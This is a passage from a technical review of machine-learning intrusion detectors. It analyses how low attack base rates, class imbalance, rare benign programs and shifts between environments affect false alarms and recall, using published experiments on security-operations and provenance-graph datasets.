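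Real base rates are often far below 0.1%. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a working security operations centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts corresponded to successful attacks. Another 27% were attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49% were correct matches on legitimate business activity. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same measurements cover 227 attacks among 115 million alerts, or 0.0002%. The two percentages are compatible if each attack raised about 50 alerts. Both count only events that a detector had already flagged as suspicious, so attacks must be rarer still among all events.

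### Correcting a score for a different attack share

Many detectors output a score between 0 and 1 that is meant as the probability of an attack. Such a score is valid only for the attack share in the training data. The correction follows from Bayes' theorem, which is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. Let R be the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more common the event's features are among attacks than among benign events. For a score s from a model trained with attack share a,

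s / (1 − s) = R × a / (1 − a)

The correct score s′ at base rate b satisfies the same equation with b in place of a. If R is the same in both places, dividing one equation by the other eliminates it:

s′ / (1 − s′) = s / (1 − s) × [b / (1 − b)] / [a / (1 − a)]

Solving for s′ gives

s′ = s(b/a) / [s(b/a) + (1 − s)(1 − b)/(1 − a)]

Elkan proves an equivalent formula, and *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) extends it to any number of classes, so it also covers attack types. Suppose half of the training examples were attacks and the detector gives an event a score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1. If attacks are 0.1% of events where the detector is used, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.001 / 0.999 = 0.009, and the probability of an attack is about 0.9%.

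The correction never changes the order of the scores, so it has the same effect as moving the threshold. In this example, the corrected probability of an attack exceeds 50% only if the original score exceeds 0.999. A random forest with 100 trees, scored by the share of trees that vote for attack, has no scores between 0.99 and 1. If 99 trees vote for attack, the corrected probability is 9%. If all 100 do, it is 100%, which is more certainty than 100 votes can justify.

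The correction requires the base rate, which is usually unknown in a new environment. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They start with the class's share of the training data, use it to correct the scores on the new data, take the average corrected score as the next estimate, and repeat until the estimate settles. In one test, they trained a neural network on two equally common classes and applied it to artificial data where one class made up 10%. The method estimated 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. If attacks are 0.1% of events, overestimating their share by the same 4.7 percentage points would turn the corrected score of 0.9% given above into 31%.

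All this assumes that R stays the same, which means that attacks look the same in both places and so does benign activity. This is seldom true when a detector moves to a new site. Suppose that the features behind the score of 0.9 occur in 9% of attacks and 1% of benign events at head office, so R is 9. If 5% of benign events at the branch have these features because its drawing program uploads large files, R falls to 1.8 and the probability of an attack is 0.18%, a fifth of the corrected score. A different mix of attack types would also change R.

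*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* relaxes the assumption by dividing each class into subclasses and letting only their shares change. This could handle an accounting program that is rare at head office and common at the branch, but not the drawing program, which has no training examples and therefore no share to adjust.

Setting a threshold from a false-positive budget does not require a base rate, but benign scores must have the same distribution where the threshold is set and where it is used. When Alemayehu and colleagues trained their neural network on one day's recordings and tested it on another's, a 1% budget produced a false positive rate of 45%. They suspect that the order of the records caused this. The network reads 16 flows at a time, and one file, which held 45% of the test day's benign records, was in random order, so the network usually read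 a benign flow from that file together with many attack flows. If they are right, the failure came from how the dataset was stored and had little to do with differences between the two days.

### Two experiments on attack share

The clearest experiment on attack share is in *Effect of Imbalanced Datasets on Security of Industrial IoT Using Machine Learning* by Zolanvari, Teixeira and Jain (2018). They built a small water-storage plant as an industrial test system, with a controller that switched pumps and valves. They attacked it by overwriting the controller's commands, in one case until the tank overflowed, and trained a neural network to recognise the attacks from 23 features of the network traffic. Every run used 10,000 attack examples and 80% of the data for training. They changed the attack share by varying only the amount of benign traffic.

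| Attack share | Attack examples | Benign examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| 0.7% | 10,000 | 1,418,572 |
| 0.3% | 10,000 | 3,323,334 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |

Recall was lower when attacks made up less of the data, and at 0.1% the network detected hardly any of them. Accuracy barely changed, because almost all the test data was benign. The network had about 8,000 attacks to learn from in every run, so a lack of attack examples cannot explain the lower recall. When Zolanvari and colleagues used SMOTE, a resampling method that adds synthetic attacks interpolated from existing ones, the network missed none at 0.3% and about 57% at 0.1%. The improvement suggests that the original examples contained information the network had not used.

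An attack share of 0.1% is not a general limit, however, because the result comes from one kind of attack and one neural network. *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification* (2026) cites earlier studies in which random forests tended to keep a higher recall than simple linear models as imbalance grew. Zolanvari and colleagues also reported no threshold-independent measure, so the network may still have ranked attacks above benign traffic at 0.1%. In that case, a lower threshold would have restored much of the recall.

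Teuwen and colleagues used data from a real security operations centre to test DeepCASE, a system that sorts alerts other software has already raised. DeepCASE compares each alert, and the alerts that preceded it on the same machine, with groups that an analyst has labelled. If no group fits, it passes the alert to the analyst. The data consisted of 24.5 million alerts from an educational institution, collected over five weeks in 2022. No real incident occurred in that time, so the researchers replayed ten successful attacks, which raised 616 alerts. They then removed the alerts of noisy detection rules in three increasingly strict steps. As a control, they removed the same number of benign alerts at random.

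| Version of the data | Benign alerts in test | Incident alerts recognised, noisy rules removed | Incident alerts recognised, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 19.4 million | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Light filter | 3.4 million | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Medium filter | 218,000 | 54.3% | 49.2% |
| Strict filter | 78,000 | 71.7% | 72.8% |

The number of incident alerts stayed at about 616 throughout. Removing benign alerts at random worked about as well as removing noisy rules, so the improvement did not depend on which benign alerts were removed. Even without filtering, DeepCASE rarely mistook an incident for benign activity, but it passed 104,133 benign alerts to the analyst along with 610 incident alerts, so the harm was mostly extra work for the analyst.

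In a regression over 80 runs, label imbalance had by far the largest effect on performance, with a coefficient of −1.03, against −0.04 for the variety of alert sequences and −0.01 for dataset size. The study isolates the cause less well than these figures suggest. Teuwen and colleagues had to leave out imbalance among alert types because it correlated so closely with label imbalance, and they acknowledge that it may account for part of the effect. Their control for dataset size kept the original proportion of incidents, which leaves only two or three incident alerts at the strictest level, so it cannot show that the number of incidents is unimportant. They also copied some incident alerts from the test data into the training data and filtered both sets in the same way, so DeepCASE would probably not reach 72% at a centre that keeps its noisy rules.

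### Scarcity in proportion and in number

Both experiments kept the number of attack examples roughly constant, and detection still collapsed as the number of benign examples grew. In these experiments, the shrinking proportion of attacks caused the decline. Detection can often be restored without new attack examples by lowering the decision threshold or giving attacks more weight in training. However, catching more attacks in these ways usually produces more false alarms, so a low base rate remains a problem.

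Having too few attack examples is a different problem from having a low proportion of them, and no threshold can solve it. A detector trained on examples from one SQL injection campaign has no information about how other campaigns look, whether those examples make up 0.001% of the training data or half of it. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2026) tested 14 detectors on simulated industrial data with 1,000 to 10,000 training examples and found that performance on new data dropped with the smaller sets. Large neural networks may suffer from both problems. A network that fits every training example perfectly does not have to accept errors on one class to reduce them on another, yet *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) describes such models as particularly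 sensitive to imbalance. This is probably because they fit the few rare examples too narrowly to recognise others of the same class.

Having few attack examples also makes a detector's failures hard to notice. A test set with 30% of the 21 SQL injection flows in CIC-IDS2017 contains about six of them. A detector that catches only 61% of such flows would still catch all six in about one in 20 tests, even if the flows came from six separate campaigns.

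## How rare programs become false alarms in a new environment

A detector tends to miss attacks that are rare in its training data, and it usually raises false alarms on benign programs that are rare there. These false alarms can multiply on a machine where such a program is common. This is easiest to see in an anomaly detector that learns to reconstruct benign activity.

### From a small share of the training error to an alarm

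An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. The compression forces it to rely on regularities in the training data, so it usually rebuilds familiar activity more accurately than unfamiliar activity. The difference between input and output, called the reconstruction error, is the anomaly score.

Theseus, a host detector that Guerra and colleagues built for their comparison, works this way. It divides a provenance graph into 15-minute windows and represents each process as a list of numbers, z. The network reconstructs this list as ẑ, and the process's score is ‖z − ẑ‖², the sum of squared differences between the two lists. Training minimises the average score of the processes in each window.

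If behaviour group g supplies a share π_g of the training examples and has an average error of L_g, then

average error = Σ π_g L_g

Suppose one number describes each process, 0 for a web server and 10 for a compiler, and a model has to give the same output for every process. The output with the smallest average squared error is the mean of the training data, which depends on the shares of web servers and compilers in that data.

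| Compiler's share of training data | Best output | Error on web server | Error on compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 81 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 98 |

With a threshold of 50, the compiler never raises an alarm in the top row and always raises one in the other two. The compiler behaves the same way in all three rows, and only its share of the training data differs.

A real autoencoder can give different outputs for different inputs, so the conflict is less severe. A network large enough to rebuild both programs exactly would not have to favour either. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) therefore assumes a model of limited capacity. The paper aims to treat a large and a small group of normal examples equally. It explains that ordinary training concentrates on the frequent patterns of the large group and leaves the small one with higher reconstruction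 errors. To correct this, it gives the two groups different weights in the average.

*RAPPER* (2020) reports an early case of such a false alarm in a ransomware detector that monitors a processor's built-in event counters. Its developers ran harmless benchmark programs that measure computer speed with server and multimedia tasks, and the reconstruction error narrowly passed the threshold in the first time window. These programs differed greatly from the normal activity the detector had learned, so the false alarm came from a gap in what the training data covered rather than rarity alone. Bilot and colleagues list software updates, administrative maintenance and authorised bursts of activity as other legitimate events that often score highly. Benchmark datasets seldom label such events separately, which makes it hard to measure how many false alarms they cause.

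Busy programs have an additional risk of false alarms in detectors such as Velox, where a node's score is the largest error among its edges. If each edge independently has a probability q of exceeding the threshold, a node with m edges raises an alarm with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. For q = 0.0001, this probability is 1% with 100 edges and 63% with 10,000. Edges from one program are not independent, so the figures will differ, but more edges still mean more chances of a large error. For a similar reason, Moon and colleagues warn that a threshold set on a short recording may not suit a longer one.

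A rare or new program does not always raise an alarm, however. According to *Reconstruction Error-based Anomaly Detection with Few Outlying Examples* (2023), autoencoders often learn to reconstruct anomalies well too. A new drawing program may therefore raise no alarm if it opens files and connects to servers much as familiar programs do. An attack that resembles familiar activity can also escape detection.

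### How a rare program can hide an attack

Rare benign activity can also push the threshold too high. Many host detectors use the highest score in the benign validation data as their threshold, so a single unusual process can determine it. Suppose ordinary programs score up to 0.3, a quarterly accounting program scores 0.9, and an attack scores 0.6. If the accounting program runs on the validation day, the threshold is 0.9 and the detector misses the attack. If it doesn't run that day, the threshold is 0.3, and the detector catches the attack but raises a false alarm when the accounting program runs at the end of the quarter.

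Guerra and colleagues measured how much a threshold of this kind can hide a model's ability to detect attacks. On THEIA's E3 recording, they lowered the threshold of the trained Theseus models to 0.6 times the highest benign validation score. Average F1 rose from 0.251 to 0.623, while the false positive rate rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0003. On TRACE, lowering Velox's threshold to 0.3 times its original value raised F1 from zero to 0.162, with a false positive rate of 0.0026. On CADETS and FiveDirections, no threshold they tried recovered many attack processes.

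The THEIA result shows that the models ranked many attack processes above nearly all benign ones, but the threshold kept those attacks from being flagged. It doesn't establish that a rare program had set the threshold. An operator also couldn't have chosen the factor of 0.6 in advance, because its advantage was apparent only from the test data. On CADETS, the scores of attacks and benign processes overlapped. Guerra and colleagues consider this overlap consistent with detectors that respond to novelty, because unfamiliar names and paths raise the scores of both attacks and unusual benign processes.

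A threshold that depends on one score may also be unstable. Moon and colleagues trained a corrected version of Velox 40 times on the same CADETS data, changing only the random seed of the text embedding. Four of the models raised more than 1,000 alerts each, while the others averaged fewer than four. The models themselves also differed, so the threshold may not be the only cause.

A percentile threshold is less sensitive to a single process than the maximum validation score. The PIDSMaker version of NodLink, for example, uses the 90th percentile, so about 10% of the validation processes score above the threshold. Rare programs that together make up less than 10% of the validation processes could all score above it and raise an alarm every time they run. The maximum protects a rare program from false alarms if it appears in the validation data, but risks missing attacks. A percentile reduces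 that risk but causes more false alarms, which may fall mostly on rare programs.

### Small disjuncts in supervised detectors

Small disjuncts are a related weakness of supervised detectors. A small disjunct is a rule in a trained classifier, such as a single path through a decision tree, that covers few training examples. In *Mining with Rarity*, Weiss (2004) distinguishes small disjuncts from rare cases, which are small but meaningful groups in the data.

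Suppose one path in a decision tree covers flows that last over an hour and send more than a gigabyte. Only four training flows follow it, all from a monthly backup, which is too few to set these limits accurately. If the backup at another office takes 50 minutes, its flows follow a different path and may be grouped with examples of data theft.

Small groups are also more vulnerable to wrong labels. In an illustration by Weiss, two mislabelled examples stop the classifier from learning a rare case, while four don't affect a common one. Methods that guard against overfitting can also prevent it from learning rare cases, because they remove rules supported by too few examples. If the two classes are equally common, the n examples a rule covers would all belong to its predicted class by chance with probability ½ⁿ, which first falls below 1% at n = 7. A significance test at the 1% level would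 therefore delete the backup rule. Keeping every small rule would preserve errors caused by noise, but Weiss reports that removing all small rules increased the overall error rate.

Japkowicz (2000), in *Learning from Imbalanced Data Sets*, argued from experiments that class imbalance itself hinders standard classifiers, at least neural networks. Jo and Japkowicz (2004), in *Class imbalances versus small disjuncts*, instead attributed the problem to small disjuncts. Weiss's later study, *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, supports the view that small disjuncts matter. Across thirty real-world datasets, they had a much higher error rate than large ones and caused many, if not most, of the errors.

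That finding may overstate the problem for rare benign programs. In *Research on Small Disjuncts*, Weiss explains that small disjuncts have a higher error rate partly because they belong disproportionately to the minority class, whose predictions are wrong more often anyway. Benign activity, however, is usually the majority class. Most decision-tree methods also label a branch that has no training examples with the most common class. A tree trained on mostly benign traffic would treat an unfamiliar program in such a branch as benign, whereas one trained on NF-BoT-IoT-v2, where 99.64% of flows are attacks, would flag it. Balancing the classes could therefore increase false alarms on rare benign programs while helping the detector find rare attacks.

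### The false positive rate as a sum over groups

For either kind of detector, the overall false positive rate is an average over behaviour groups:

false positive rate = Σ π_g f_g

Here π_g is the share of benign events in the detector's environment that come from group g, and f_g is the share of that group's events that the detector flags. In an invented example, a detector trained on a server is moved unchanged to a software developer's machine.

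| Behaviour group | Group's false positive rate | Share on server | Contribution on server | Share on developer's machine | Contribution on developer's machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 0.1% | 95% | 0.095% | 20% | 0.02% |
| Scheduled jobs | 1% | 4.9% | 0.049% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Compiler | 60% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 60% | 36% |
| Total | | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 36% |

The false positive rate rises about 180-fold, although the detector treats each program exactly as before. In a million benign events, it raises about 2,000 false alarms on the server and about 362,000 on the developer's machine. If one event in 1,000 is an attack and the detector catches 90% of attacks on both machines, precision falls from 31% to 0.25%.

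The problem would be hard to notice in tests on the server, because a test set of 10,000 benign events contains only about ten from the compiler, and these produce only about six false alarms. An improvement would be equally hard to notice. Reducing the compiler's false positive rate from 60% to 1% would lower the total rate on the server only from 0.20% to 0.15%, but on the developer's machine it would lower the total from 36% to 0.8%. Someone who selects models by their overall false positive rate on the server could easily choose one that is slightly better on the web server's events and much worse on the compiler's.

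A coverage gap adds another term. If programs without training examples supply a share u of the benign events, and the detector flags a share f_new of their events, then

false positive rate = (1 − u) × (rate on known groups) + u × f_new

Suppose the server keeps its old mix of activity but also starts running a new program, which supplies 5% of the events and has a false positive rate of 80%. The overall false positive rate rises from 0.2% to 4.2%. A developer can estimate the rates for the other groups from held-out data, but needs recordings of the new program to estimate its rate, f_new.

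The calculation assumes that group rates are the same in both environments. They may differ if a detector also uses information about neighbouring nodes in a provenance graph, since the same compiler may exchange files with different programs on each machine. A new threshold would also change the group rates. If the operator set it to the highest benign score on the developer's machine, most compiler alarms would disappear, but so would alerts for any attack that scored lower than the compiler.

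### Four changes between environments

Moving a detector to a new environment can change the data in at least four ways. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives general terms for such changes. The table applies these terms to a detector that moves from a head office to a branch.

| Change | Example at the branch | General term | Can reweighting existing data repair it? |
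|---|---|---|---|
| Different attack share | Attackers target the branch ten times as often | Class-prior shift | Yes, if attacks and benign activity otherwise look the same |
| Different group frequencies | Developers run a compiler all day that head office used once a month | Class-conditional shift | Yes, if head office recorded enough varied examples |
| New groups | Designers use a drawing program that head office never had | Change of support (the set of cases that can occur) | No |
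| Different meaning | Remote administration is routine at head office, but at the branch only an intruder would do it | Class-posterior shift | Only if the data contain examples with the meaning that applies at the branch |

Reweighting multiplies each training example's error by a weight. For behaviour groups, the appropriate weight is

w_g = share of group g in the new environment / share of group g in the training data

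In the invented example, the weights for the developer's machine are 0.2/0.95 = 0.21 for the web server, 0.2/0.049 = 4.1 for scheduled jobs and 0.6/0.001 = 600 for the compiler. Each group then contributes to the average training error in proportion to its share on the new machine. Fang and colleagues prove that, with correct weights, any classifier's expected training error equals its expected error in the new environment, provided the training data cover every kind of case that occurs there. *Mandoline* (2021) points out that very large weights shrink the effective sample size, because a few examples dominate.

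The same method corrects for a change in the share of attacks, using one weight for attacks and another for benign events. An anomaly detector trained only on benign data doesn't need this correction.

#### Why no weight can fill a coverage gap

The drawing program has no training examples to reweight. For any model,

error at the branch = weighted training error + Σ (share × error) over the new groups

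The training objective omits the last sum, whatever weights the developer chooses. Fang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for classifiers, that the weighted training error is always lower than the true error when the new environment contains cases that the training data lack. Training can therefore appear to go well while the detector handles the drawing program badly.

Such a model doesn't have to fail on new cases. Fang and colleagues demonstrate this with red and blue points in a grid of four squares, where the training data come only from the two squares on the left. In one arrangement of the colours, reweighting still produced a good classifier for all four squares, presumably because the pattern on the left continued on the right. In another, reweighting failed completely, and no one could have told from the training data which arrangement applied.

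Their own method succeeded in both cases, but it used new data, one labelled example from each of the four squares. It used the examples from the left squares to help set the weights and added those from the right squares directly to the training data. The equivalent for the branch office would be to record the drawing program's activity and add some of it to the training set.

Whether a program counts as new also depends on what data the detector uses. *How Far Should We Need to Go* identifies changed file names, command-line parameters and network addresses as a separate cause of false alarms, and the main one for NodLink, which relies heavily on such text. If an update changes a program's folder but not its behaviour, a detector that uses paths may face a coverage gap, while one that uses only event types gets the same input as before. Better features, such as paths with the version-specific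 part removed, could help in this case without more examples.

#### When the same behaviour changes its meaning

*How Far Should We Need to Go* also describes an experiment in which the same action seems to have meant different things on two machines. The researchers trained detectors on a real user's computer and tested them on the isolated machine where they had planted a backdoor. Most of the detectors separated attack from benign activity less well than when they were trained on the isolated machine's own start-up activity. According to the paper, the user often downloaded files and opened network connections, as the attacker did, so these actions no longer stood out. Attackers can exploit this overlap by using programs that are already installed, a practice known as living off the land.

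If remote administration produces identical features at both offices, no single rule based on those features can be right in both places. If the head office data include some hostile remote administration sessions, the developer could adapt a supervised detector to the branch by giving those sessions more weight and removing the benign ones. If every recorded session was benign, the data contain no examples of these features labeled as an attack, and reweighting fails for the same reason as with the drawing program.

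If an action is normal at head office but hostile at the branch, the developer of an anomaly detector can delete it from the training data, and the detector may then flag it as unfamiliar. The developer cannot make the opposite correction for an action that is hostile at head office but normal at the branch, because the benign training data contain no examples of it to emphasise. In both cases, someone has to know whether the action is normal or hostile at the branch. Unlabelled recordings from the branch could show how often people use remote administration there, but not whether they have permission.

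## Tests of host detectors on rare and unseen programs

Measuring how often rare or new activity causes false alarms requires recordings of real activity, because invented programs can only illustrate how it happens. The most direct evidence comes from a working computer whose activity kept changing.

### False alarms on a changeable computer

For *How Far Should We Need to Go*, researchers from Tsinghua University and Tencent collected data from customers of two security services, one for Windows computers with about 5,000 users and one for Linux cloud servers with about 10,000. They ran five published host detectors with default settings on a few of the machines, including the Windows computer described earlier, whose activity changed every day. After a day of training, the detectors monitored that computer for a week with no attack under way.

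| Detector | Basis of its anomaly score | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | A node's distance from benign nodes | Over 23% |
| Flash | Errors in predicting a node's type | Over 23% |
| NodLink | How unusual a process is, largely from its command line | Over 23% |
| Kairos | Unusual edges | Under 12% |
| Orthrus | Errors in predicting an edge's type | Under 1% |

Orthrus raised few alerts here because its default settings make it raise very few of any kind. On the isolated machine with the planted backdoor, it flagged an average of one of the 44 malicious nodes. The paper attributes Kairos's relatively low rate to how little the edges changed on this computer.

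Rare activity caused about half of the false alarms from Magic and Flash. The others came from activity that was new, or whose file names, command lines or addresses had changed. Magic doesn't use names or command lines as features, so new activity probably caused most of its other false alarms, making it about as important as rare activity for Magic, at least on this computer.

These proportions count nodes rather than programs. The 2,000 scripts under `svchost.exe` mentioned earlier each produced a false alarm, so a few behaviour groups may account for much of the "rare" half. Adding examples of those groups to the training data could remove many alarms, but it would do little to prevent false alarms on other rare programs.

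The scripted DARPA machines are a much easier test, since far fewer of their processes have many unknown log entries. New activity can still cause false alarms on scripted data. Moon and colleagues found that most of one model's false alarms on ClearScope came from network connections absent from its training data.

### Grouping similar alarms

An analyst who recognises one of the `svchost.exe` scripts as harmless can dismiss the rest with it. *How Far Should We Need to Go* proposes an automatic version of this step. It describes each process by the objects it uses, which are files, network connections and other processes. Each object gets the weight

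number of times the process uses it × log(number of processes / number of processes that use it)

Objects that few processes use therefore get more weight. Among 2,000 processes, a library that 1,000 of them load has a factor of ln 2 = 0.7 per use, while a file that only two of them open has a factor of ln 1,000 = 6.9. The Louvain algorithm, a standard way to find clusters in a network, then groups processes with similar weights into communities. The method treats all processes in a community of more than 20 processes as false alarms.

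On NodLink's alerts, this reduced the false positive rate from about 25% to about 10%. There were about a third as many communities as false alarms, so an analyst who checks one process per community has about two thirds less work.

Dismissing large communities is risky because attacks can also be repetitive. The same paper describes an attack that took over more than 2,000 cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. On one of these servers, NodLink correctly flagged 27,329 malicious nodes, but they came from only 112 distinct entities because the attack ran the same executable files repeatedly. If those processes behaved alike, the grouping rule would dismiss many of them. The paper does not report how many true alerts the rule discards, and it lists preserving them as a goal for further research. Showing the analyst one alert from every community would avoid this risk but save less work.

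The mining attack also shows how much the unit of counting matters.

| Detector | Alerts that are correct, counted by node | Alerts that are correct, counted by entity |
|---|---|---|
| NodLink | 41% | 26% |
| Magic | 12% | 1.3% |

Precision is lower when counted by entity than by node because malicious entities produced far more flagged nodes each than benign ones. For Magic, 125 malicious entities produced 14,808 flagged nodes, about 118 each, while 9,854 benign entities produced 112,846, about 11 each. An analyst who investigates programs one at a time would see precision closer to the per-entity figures.

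### Repetition in the benchmarks

If a recording consists mostly of jobs that repeat on a schedule, a detector can have a very low false positive rate without coping well with anything else. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2025), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Logs*, examined whether this happens in the public datasets. Their unit is the neighbourhood of a process in the provenance graph, and they use autocorrelation to find neighbourhoods that recur at regular intervals. If x_t is the number of times a neighbourhood occurs in minute t, and x̄ is the average, its autocorrelation at an interval of k minutes is in standard form

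r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

A job that runs once an hour has a value near 1 at k = 60. Liu and colleagues looked for such patterns in the training data to identify behaviour that occurs at predictable times in the test data. They tested four detectors, including Flash and Kairos, on the DARPA recordings, OpTC, and the ATLAS and ATLASv2 datasets.

For all four detectors, synthetic background activity greatly inflated the true negative rate, which is the share of benign events that a detector correctly does not flag. Liu and colleagues also measured how much of each attack consisted of neighbourhoods that occurred as benign activity in training, and how much was new. They found that conspicuous attacks, with much new behaviour, raised the true positive rate. Both rates can therefore be high because of the dataset.

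The false positive rate is a sum over behaviour groups, so an invented example can show how large the inflation might be. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of repetitive benign events and 10% of all other benign events.

| Repetitive share of benign activity | True negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 9.0% |

The true negative rate looks good in every row, but false alarms increase about 15-fold from the first row to the last. Real activity can also be regular, and autocorrelation cannot distinguish a real server's nightly backup from a script that imitates a user.

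### A list of familiar programs as a detector

If attacks in the benchmarks stand out because their programs have unfamiliar names, a list of familiar names should catch them. Guerra and colleagues built such a list for four E3 recordings. It contains every executable name and path from the training period, and any process not on it raises an alert. They compared it with four learned detectors (Velox, Orthrus, Magic and their own Theseus), whose thresholds they set to the highest benign validation score.

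| Recording | Attack processes caught by the list | False positive rate of the list | F1 of the list | Best F1 of a learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | 1% | 0.12% | 0.021 | 0.007 (Velox) |
| FiveDirections | 4% | 0.14% | 0.006 | 0 |
| TRACE | 82% | 0.03% | 0.107 | 0.008 (Theseus) |
| THEIA | 60% | 0.24% | 0.273 | 0.251 (Theseus) |

The list had the best F1 and Matthews coefficient on all four recordings, and the best scores at the chosen thresholds on two Windows machines from ATLASv2. But on CADETS and FiveDirections, it ranked first only because every detector did badly. It caught 1% of the attack processes on CADETS, and only one of its 322 alerts on FiveDirections was correct.

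CADETS contains little information for a model to learn from. Its nearly 225,000 processes share only 130 distinct command strings, and simple commands such as `sleep` and `top` dominate. In FiveDirections, only 3.1% of processes have a recorded command line. More capable models cannot show an advantage on data like this, so the poor results are weak evidence of how they would perform with better records.

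The list identifies programs by name and path and flags exactly those absent from the training data, so its false positive rate equals the share of benign test processes that fall into a coverage gap. On these four machines, that share is at most 0.24%. The machines were the same in training and testing, and their scripted users seldom started a new program.

The false positive rate is much higher if the list contains full command lines instead. On TRACE, it rose from 0.03% to 27.7% and the number of alerts rose from 700 to 690,666, while the share of attack processes caught rose from 82% to 98%. On THEIA, the false positive rate rose from 0.24% to 9.2%, while the share of attack processes caught rose by only three percentage points. More than a quarter of TRACE's benign test processes were therefore "new" when judged by their full command lines, but almost none were under the other definition.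 A learned detector that reads command lines will have the same problem unless it can treat slightly different ones as alike.

#### A learned detector that does better

The results on THEIA are the main evidence that learning adds something. Theseus ranked attack processes far better there than the other learned detectors, with an average precision of 0.551 against 0.088 for Magic, the next best. Lowering its threshold to 0.6 times the original value, as described earlier, raised its F1 to 0.623, more than twice that of the list of names, with about an eighth of the list's false positive rate. A model of behaviour might also detect an attacker who uses only programs already on the machine, which a list of names cannot do.

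Guerra and colleagues connect this result with the quality of the text in each recording, which they measure as the share of non-empty text fields times the average entropy, in bits, of the words in them. THEIA scores 6.72 (0.87 × 7.72), FiveDirections 3.97, TRACE 2.95 and CADETS 1.74 (0.24 × 7.25). The explanation is plausible, but four recordings can't establish it, particularly as they also differ in attacks and workload. FiveDirections scores higher than TRACE, yet the learned detectors caught little or nothing on FiveDirections. The score also depends on the variety of words, so it doesn't measure how many programs a machine runs or how evenly they share its activity.

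The settings of THEIA's workload generator changed during the exercise, so Guerra and colleagues used only the last, stable period to avoid the resulting artefacts. Theseus was trained on one day of that period and tested on the following two. Using only the stable period makes the comparison of detectors cleaner, but it also removes the kind of change that a detector would meet on another machine.

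### Training on one machine and testing on another

*How Far Should We Need to Go* tested detectors both on the machine they were trained on and on different machines. The researchers planted a backdoor on an isolated Windows machine and another on an isolated Linux machine. They trained each detector on benign start-up activity from the machine under test, from the other isolated machine, or, for the Windows test, from a real user's computer. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance level.

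| Test machine | Training data | Magic | Flash | Orthrus | Kairos | NodLink | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Same machine | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.867 |
| Windows | Real user's Windows computer | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.599 |
| Windows | Isolated Linux machine | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.486 |
| Linux | Same machine | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.506 |
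| Linux | Isolated Windows machine | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.642 |

On the Windows machine, the mean fell by 26.77 percentage points when the training data came from the real user and by 38.03 points when it came from Linux. The mean rose by about 13.6 points when the training data came from Windows and the test data from Linux.

#### Why richer training data lowered the scores on Windows

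The real user's data contained more kinds of activity than the isolated machine's start-up data, and this reduced false alarms for some detectors. Kairos raised about 1,000 instead of 2,821, and NodLink raised 562 instead of 1,056. But Kairos also caught an average of only 16.5 of the 44 malicious nodes, instead of 42. The paper attributes this drop to the overlap, described earlier, between the user's activity and the attacker's.

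More varied training data did not reduce false alarms for every detector. When trained on data from the user's computer, Flash raised 19,584 false alarms out of 23,573 benign nodes, up from 1,123. This suggests that much of the isolated machine's activity was unfamiliar to the model, despite the greater variety in its training data.

#### Why scores rose on Linux

The researchers link the rise on Linux to the Windows data, which was more balanced and diverse. Process nodes dominate the Linux data. If that explanation is right, a detector can learn more about normal behaviour from varied data recorded on a different operating system than from monotonous data recorded on the one it will monitor. The improvements for Magic and Flash fit this explanation.

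The other three results are less convincing. When trained on the Linux machine's own data, Orthrus and Kairos did worse than guessing, ranking most malicious nodes below most benign ones. Training on Windows data raised their results toward 0.5, the level expected from guessing, and lowered NodLink's toward it. All three would also move toward 0.5 if training on Windows data left the node scores with little relation to the attack.

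Better ranking also didn't produce usable alerts. Flash had an area under the curve of 0.93, but at its default threshold it flagged only about two of 842 malicious nodes, along with 30 benign ones. Kairos flagged all 842, but also 963 of the 988 benign nodes. (The paper's table gives Kairos a false positive rate of 49%, apparently because the denominator counts the 963 flagged nodes twice. The correct rate is 97%.) Both detectors would have needed their thresholds adjusted on the Linux machine to be useful.

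Some of the loss between operating systems probably has little to do with which programs run on them. Liu, Inam and colleagues (2026), in *How to Effectively Trace Provenance on Windows Endpoint Detection & Response Telemetry*, explain that the design of Windows makes its provenance graphs far noisier than those from Linux and Unix. The same program could therefore produce quite different graphs on Windows and Linux.

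#### Distance from the training data

For Magic, *How Far Should We Need to Go* offers a measure that helps to reconcile the two results. It represents each node by a list of counts, one for each combination of node and edge types among its neighbours up to two steps away. The distance between two nodes is the square root of the summed squared differences between their lists. The measure is then

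distance of malicious test nodes from the training nodes / distance of benign test nodes from the training nodes

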